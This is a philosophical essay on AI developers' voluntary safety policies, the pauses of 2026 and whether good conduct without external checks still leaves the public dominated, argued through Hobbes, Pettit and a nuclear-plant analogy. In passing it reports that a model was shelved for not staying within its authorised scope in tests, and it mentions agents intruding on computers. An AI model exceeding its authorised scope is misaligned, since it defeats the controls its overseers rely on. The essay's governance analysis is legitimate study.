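In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House under President Biden. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored them on eight commitments, using detailed criteria and only information the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights against theft, and eleven of them scored zero on it.

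A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it, and the latter is quite likely with security. A high score does not show that the promise changed anything, since the company might have taken the same steps anyway. But to someone who has to rely on the promise, a safeguard that nobody can check is worth little more than no safeguard.

Anthropic offers some evidence that its policy changed its conduct. It says that the policy led it to develop better filters for blocking material on chemical and biological weapons, because it could not otherwise have met its own standard. Hobbes's argument is consistent with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a sovereign people cannot owe obligations to itself, but that each citizen can owe duties to the people because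 he is only a part of it. Similarly, an engineer at Anthropic has to follow the policy even if the company could change it tomorrow.

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that companies will delay their own work for safety without a law to make them. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, would reach the "critical" level of danger in its framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it held back its largest planned run of one type of training until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused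 training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

Most of these pauses followed embarrassing incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. The companies also had reason to fear new laws, and federal officials were already investigating the industry. So it is hard to know whether they would have paused if nobody had been watching. But the framework seems to have contributed to the decision of 7 August, because OpenAI acted on a danger level it had defined before knowing which model would reach it.

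Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so it evidently did not need the pledge in order to stop. But without the pledge, outsiders could no longer know in advance what would make Anthropic stop or what it would have to do before starting again. The company decided both for itself in August. People living near a reactor would be in the same position if its operator alone decided when to shut it down and when to restart it.

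### A duty that came before the policy

Repealing a rule does not remove a duty that existed before the rule. Hobbes agreed, even in the chapter where he argued that sovereigns are not bound by their own laws, because he held that the law of nature is eternal. In his view, a sovereign can repeal a statute against cruelty, but cruelty would still violate the law of nature.

In the same way, an operator that deletes its rule about broken pumps still owes the villagers reasonable care. The villagers may be able to use the deleted rule as evidence of what the operator once thought was necessary. If the operator has since learned that one pump is enough, it should be able to explain how it learned this. Hobbes thought that a judge who has made a mistake need not repeat it in the next case, and an operator need not keep a rule that turned out to be useless.

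Only some of the duties in a safety policy are self-imposed. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months probably goes beyond what it already owed anyone, so that duty could end if Anthropic withdrew the promise. The duty to safeguard against helping someone make a biological weapon doesn't depend on a promise, because the people the weapon might kill had a claim to reasonable care before Anthropic wrote any policy.

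Version 3.0 contains one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more ambitious list that it believes would help to manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted it. Anthropic says that its risk reports will address any gap between its own measures and the more ambitious list. This is unusually candid, but a company that admits to doing less than it thinks the danger calls for needs a good reason.

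### Competition as an excuse

Anthropic's excuse is that the strictest safeguards in its old policy might have been impossible without collective action. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic adds that government action on AI safety has been slow.

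In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that nobody has a reason to give up his freedom to do as he likes if other people will not give up theirs, since he would only "expose himself to prey". A careful developer might likewise lose its customers, its best staff and its influence to a careless one, without making the public any safer.

Whether the public would be safer depends on how much business the careful developer loses. Suppose two developers share a market equally, and the yearly chance of a disaster depends on whose systems people use. It would be 1.2 per cent if everyone used the systems of a reckless rival, 0.8 per cent with the other developer's present systems, and 0.4 per cent if that developer took more care. With the market split evenly, the chance is now 1 per cent. If the second developer takes more care and keeps a share *s* of the market, the percentage becomes

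0.4*s* + 1.2(1 − *s*) = 1.2 − 0.8*s*,

which is below 1 as long as *s* is more than a quarter. So the developer could lose nearly half its business and still make the world safer by being careful. With other numbers the answer might be different, but a company that relies on this excuse should be able to say roughly what its numbers are. It also has an interest in overestimating its losses, which is a good reason for requiring the Trust's approval when Anthropic argues from marginal risk.

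Some safeguards are beyond any one company, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But a company that cannot make a system safe enough on its own can often choose not to build it or not to connect it to the internet. RAND's finding shows only that Anthropic could not have both the model and the protection.

Hobbes's argument also concerns people who are a danger to one another. If a rival breaks an agreement to be careful, that may release you from your side of it, but not from what you owe to people who were never your rivals. A haulage firm whose competitors skip their brake tests may lose money by testing its own lorries, but that would hardly excuse it to a pedestrian it had run over. The villagers, too, have done nothing to the plant's operator and could not prey on it.

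Hobbes thought the laws of nature still held under competition. He argued that they always oblige people to want peace, even when it is not safe to act on them, and he proposed a common power to make it safe. In chapter 17, he argued that agreements without such a power are only words. The Accord has this weakness, because a company that kept to it could not be sure that the other five were doing the same.

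A developer that finds it too risky to be careful alone has a reason to ask for rules that also bind its rivals. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. Until such rules exist, a developer still owes reasonable care to the people its systems might harm.

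## Whether a duty faithfully kept is enough

Suppose the operator of the border plant takes all the care it owes the villagers. It has installed the second cooling system, it publishes its radiation readings in their language, and its reactor has harmed nobody in forty years. But its licence requires only one cooling system, so a new manager could switch off the second to save money, and the villagers could not stop him.

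The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people in the villagers' position have a complaint even if the controller behaves well. He is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition of political thought that began in ancient Rome and holds that people are free only if they have no master.

### The kindly master

Roman republicans considered a slave unfree even if his master was kind and let him do as he liked. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, finds the same relation in modern life. The law may give a husband powers that his wife lacks, or let an employer dismiss staff at will. Even if the husband or employer is generous, or wishes he did not have the power, the wife or employee can do as they choose only as long as he allows it.

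The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You are free to do something only if nobody else controls whether you can do it.
2. Someone who could hinder you at will has that control, even if he never uses it, unless you control his power in turn.
3. Good will affects how someone uses his power, but it gives you no control over that power.
4. So you are not free while you depend on someone's good will.

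The second premise is the controversial one, and Pettit defends it by comparing three views of freedom. On Hobbes's view, people lose their freedom only when something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher, objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought that you are free only if all the doors in front of you are open, including those you don't want to go through. Pettit adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes.

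Someone can interfere with you without dominating you, if you control the interference. The sailors who tie Ulysses to the mast restrain him completely, but they do it on his orders.

The plant's operator is a less obvious doorkeeper, because it does not want a meltdown. But it controls how well the villagers are protected. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that this kind of control can be enough for domination, because a person who decides how much danger you face also decides what you can safely do. In the village, that includes drinking the local milk and letting children play outside.

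### Harm, risk and inequality

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a local man's ten-year-old son. The man's wife said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The cars injured none of the protesters, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think the tests wronged them, because the company could expose them to danger and they had no way to prevent it.

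Other philosophers explain such complaints without mentioning domination. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) discusses some who hold that a risk is itself a harm, even if nothing comes of it. According to *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024), many accept a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed. On either view, the villagers' complaint would presumably weaken as the reactor became safer, but the complaint Pettit describes would remain as long as someone else could decide to make the reactor less safe.

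In the invented figures used earlier, the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 2,000 a year with the second cooling system and 1 in 1,000 without it. Suppose there is a 1-in-50 chance that a new manager will switch the system off at the start of next year. The manager's freedom to do so raises next year's chance of an accident from 50 to 51 in 100,000. Anyone who thinks this freedom matters a great deal must be objecting to something besides the extra risk.

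Domination also differs from inequality. Pettit accepts that some free people will travel by private aeroplane while others take the bus, provided that the rich cannot use their wealth to control the rest. Equal power does not guarantee freedom. In an example from the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, two equally skilled gunslingers live where there is no law, and each could kill the other by drawing first. Schmidt concludes that each dominates the other.

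### Whether duties can limit power

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply republican ideas to artificial intelligence in *Ethical Risk for AI*. They define an ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will fail in a responsibility to someone else. For each risk, they ask who makes the decisions, who benefits and who is exposed to the danger.

In one example, Douglas and colleagues conclude that a company running driverless taxis dominates pedestrians and other drivers but not its passengers. The passengers depend on the company, but they chose to ride and it is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice. Their only way to keep the taxis off their roads is to campaign for a ban, and within the limits of traffic law the company decides how the taxis behave. The villagers and the people insured by Medicare are in much the same position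 as the pedestrians.

But Douglas and colleagues also argue that a company's ethical responsibilities can stop this dependence from becoming domination. They say a company dominates those who depend on it if it fails in its obligation to manage a risk. This implies that the faultless operator does not dominate the villagers, since it has met all its obligations.

That is hard to accept if the kindly master dominates his slave, because the master too may believe he has a duty to be kind, and may keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans such as Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett deny that self-restraint by the powerful even reduces domination. Douglas and colleagues take their definition from Lovett, who holds that power dominates to the extent that it is not externally constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals known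 to everyone concerned. A company's responsibilities count as such a constraint if a court or regulator enforces them, but not if the company alone decides whether to fulfil them. The argument therefore seems right about enforced duties but wrong about the faultless operator's voluntary precautions.

Lovett and Pettit disagree about how much control the people affected must have over the rules. Lovett imagines a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce the rules. The rules would still be unfair, but the group's members could no longer do whatever they liked, and Lovett counts this as less domination. On his view, the villagers would be freer if the operator's own country made the second cooling system compulsory and enforced the rule. Pettit would want the villagers to have some control over the rule, because otherwise they would depend on a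 foreign parliament instead of a foreign manager. Depending on a parliament would still be an improvement, because a parliament usually takes longer to repeal a law than a manager takes to change his mind, and does it in public.

### If everyone could dominate everyone

Nearly everybody could do serious harm to somebody. A strong man could injure his weaker neighbours, and a persuasive one could talk a trusting person out of her savings. The political theorist Keith Dowding points out that some group could always gang up to stop you from doing what you want. If all these possibilities count as domination, then domination is unavoidable and there seems little point in complaining about it.

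Republicans can reply that what matters is what people can do without much difficulty or danger to themselves. The strong neighbour could break your arm, but he would probably go to prison for it. Lovett similarly argues that a group of strangers is not much of a threat if none of them can expect the others to join in. But the diners and staff of an expensive restaurant are a threat to a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet, because they can all count on one another's help to throw him out.

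This is a good reply, and it explains why the villagers differ from people who merely live near someone strong. If the operator endangered voters at home, their government could punish it, but the villagers' government has no such authority. The reply also fits the Medicare case, since OpenAI could apparently have kept quiet about the breach without breaking Australian law.

Pettit's own standard may still be too demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most citizens of a democracy have no meaningful control over their state. A villager's vote on the reactor would be one among thousands and would rarely change the result. Pettit could reply that a fair share of control is enough, but his definition of freedom would then depend on fairness, and he wanted to define freedom without moral ideas. This is awkward for his theory, but it is a weak objection to giving the villagers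 a vote.

### How likely and how bad

The political scientist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black children. It seems odd to say he dominates the white children just as much, even though he has the same power over them. Perhaps we should judge such power by how likely people are to suffer from it, and how badly. A village beside a faultless operator would then have much less to complain about than one beside a careless operator, even if neither village had any control over its operator.

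The objection is strong when money or political effort is limited. If the villagers could have either a third cooling system or a vote on the reactor, many would sensibly choose the cooling system.

But the likelihood of harm also depends on how long people must rely on someone's good will. If there were a 1-in-50 chance each year that a manager would switch off the second system, the chance of this happening within forty years would be 55 per cent. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the yearly chance was 1 in 50 or 1 in 5. AI companies have changed their policies sooner than that. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than three years after making it. People who care only about the likelihood and severity of harm therefore have good reason to want something firmer than good will, at least from a controller they will depend on for decades.

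Dependence also affects how people behave while nothing goes wrong, which probabilities don't capture. Pettit's eyeball test counts people as free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The village council might soften its complaint about the plant's noisy lorries because it wants the operator to keep the second cooling system running. Australian officials were in a similar position after the Medicare breach, when they could only ask OpenAI not to go public without their consent. Such deference is a harm even if the company behaves perfectly, though a small one compared with a meltdown.

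The faultless operator could remove the villagers' complaint by giving up some of its power, but not by behaving even better. For example, it could sign a contract that lets the village council take it to court if it switches off the second system. If the operator can take such a step but refuses without good reason, it may not have met all its duties. If no court would hear the council's case, the complaint is mainly against the two governments for not providing one that would.

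### People who can never have a say

People who will live near buried reactor waste two centuries from now cannot control what the operator does today. Corey Katz argues that republican theories that define domination in terms of social relationships cannot explain what is wrong with endangering these people. He would instead ask whether people alive today unjustly harm later generations, who cannot resist.

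Katz seems right that future people cannot share in present control. Duties and surrogates who speak for them are the most that anyone can offer them as a check on decisions made now. But controllers can limit how much they decide for future people. An operator could store its waste so that later engineers can inspect and move it, and leave them the records they would need. A developer could avoid releasing a system that nobody could withdraw. These choices would give future people some control over the danger, even though they had no say in creating it.

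### Four remedies

People who care mainly about how likely and severe harm is will favour better performance, and will support other remedies only so far as they reduce harm. Republicans have further reasons to want the other remedies. Some of these remedies let the people affected contest decisions or share control over them. Republicans have also long opposed giving all power to one person or body, which is a reason to divide power or reduce it.

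| Remedy | Border plant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance | A third cooling system | Stronger barriers between test agents and the internet |
| A right to contest decisions | A tribunal that can delay a restart if villagers object | A tribunal that can order a developer to keep its agents off a complainant's computers |
| A share in control | A joint commission, partly elected by the village, that must approve each restart | A board with members chosen by outsiders, which must approve the use of risky agents |
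| Less power in one place | A smaller reactor | Agents that can reach fewer systems |

Better performance of a duty helps everyone at risk, including people who never complain, but the controller can usually reverse the improvement. A right to contest decisions helps only people who know about them. In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them to clean rooms used by people with Covid without warning them, so they could not have objected beforehand. Services Australia was in the same position in June 2026, and a tribunal would have been useless to it without a rule requiring developers to look for intrusions and report them.

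Sharing control with the people most at risk is easier for the plant, because they live in one area and could hold an election. A few seats on an AI developer's board could not represent everyone its agents might endanger, though governments could jointly choose who fills them.

Making a technology less powerful needs no elections and protects people whom nobody has identified. A smaller reactor has less radioactive material to release, and an agent that cannot reach a hospital's computers cannot damage them. But the public loses whatever good the larger reactor or the more capable agent would have done.

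Another way to reduce people's dependence on a relationship, according to Lovett's earlier work, is to make it easier to leave. The operator could offer to buy any villager's house at the price it would fetch if there were no reactor nearby. This would help those willing to move. Such an offer has no real equivalent for AI, because few people could avoid every organisation whose computers an agent might enter.

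### When wider control spreads the danger

A developer could give up its exclusive control of a model by publishing the weights. Other people would then no longer depend on one company's decisions, but anyone with a copy could use it without asking anybody else. Suppose that each holder has a chance *p* of causing a disaster with the model in a given year, and that *n* holders act independently. The chance of at least one disaster is

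1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 0.1 per cent with one holder and about 63 per cent with a thousand.

On Schmidt's view, publishing the weights would not end domination, because the holders would be like his gunslingers, each at the mercy of the others. Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees about the gunslingers, because he thinks domination requires unequal status and so equals cannot dominate one another. If he is right, publishing the weights might reduce domination while putting everyone in greater danger. The reduction would not be worth the danger, so domination cannot be the only thing to consider.

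Sharing control is safer when several parties must agree before anyone acts. If a developer and an outside board each approved one dangerous experiment in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in a hundred. In practice, the board might rely on the developer's information and repeat its mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

Requiring agreement is dangerous when a system has to stop quickly. If the plant's operator needed the commission's consent to shut down an overheating reactor, the delay could cause the accident the commission was meant to prevent. A better rule would require both to agree before the reactor starts but let either one stop it. The same rule could apply to an AI developer's agents.

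But if the village's representatives could shut the plant down whenever they liked, its customers, including hospitals, would depend on the villagers' good will. One safeguard would be for a shutdown order to lapse after a month unless a tribunal confirmed a real danger.

Sharing information creates a similar conflict. The villagers' representatives cannot judge the plant's defences without knowing about them, but publishing the details would help a saboteur. The operator could show them to a few representatives who had passed security checks. The other villagers would then have to trust those representatives, and should at least be able to vote them out.

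Containing a hazard may even require fewer controllers. A government might decide that advanced AI is too dangerous for several competing companies and put all the work in one closely guarded laboratory. A model could then escape or be stolen from fewer places, but the government would gain a great deal of power. Pettit asks who will protect people from the state, since a state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another can also dominate them. The government's own citizens might control such a laboratory through elections and courts. People in other countries would have no vote and fewer companies to play off against one another, so they would need their own governments to have a say in what the laboratory could build.
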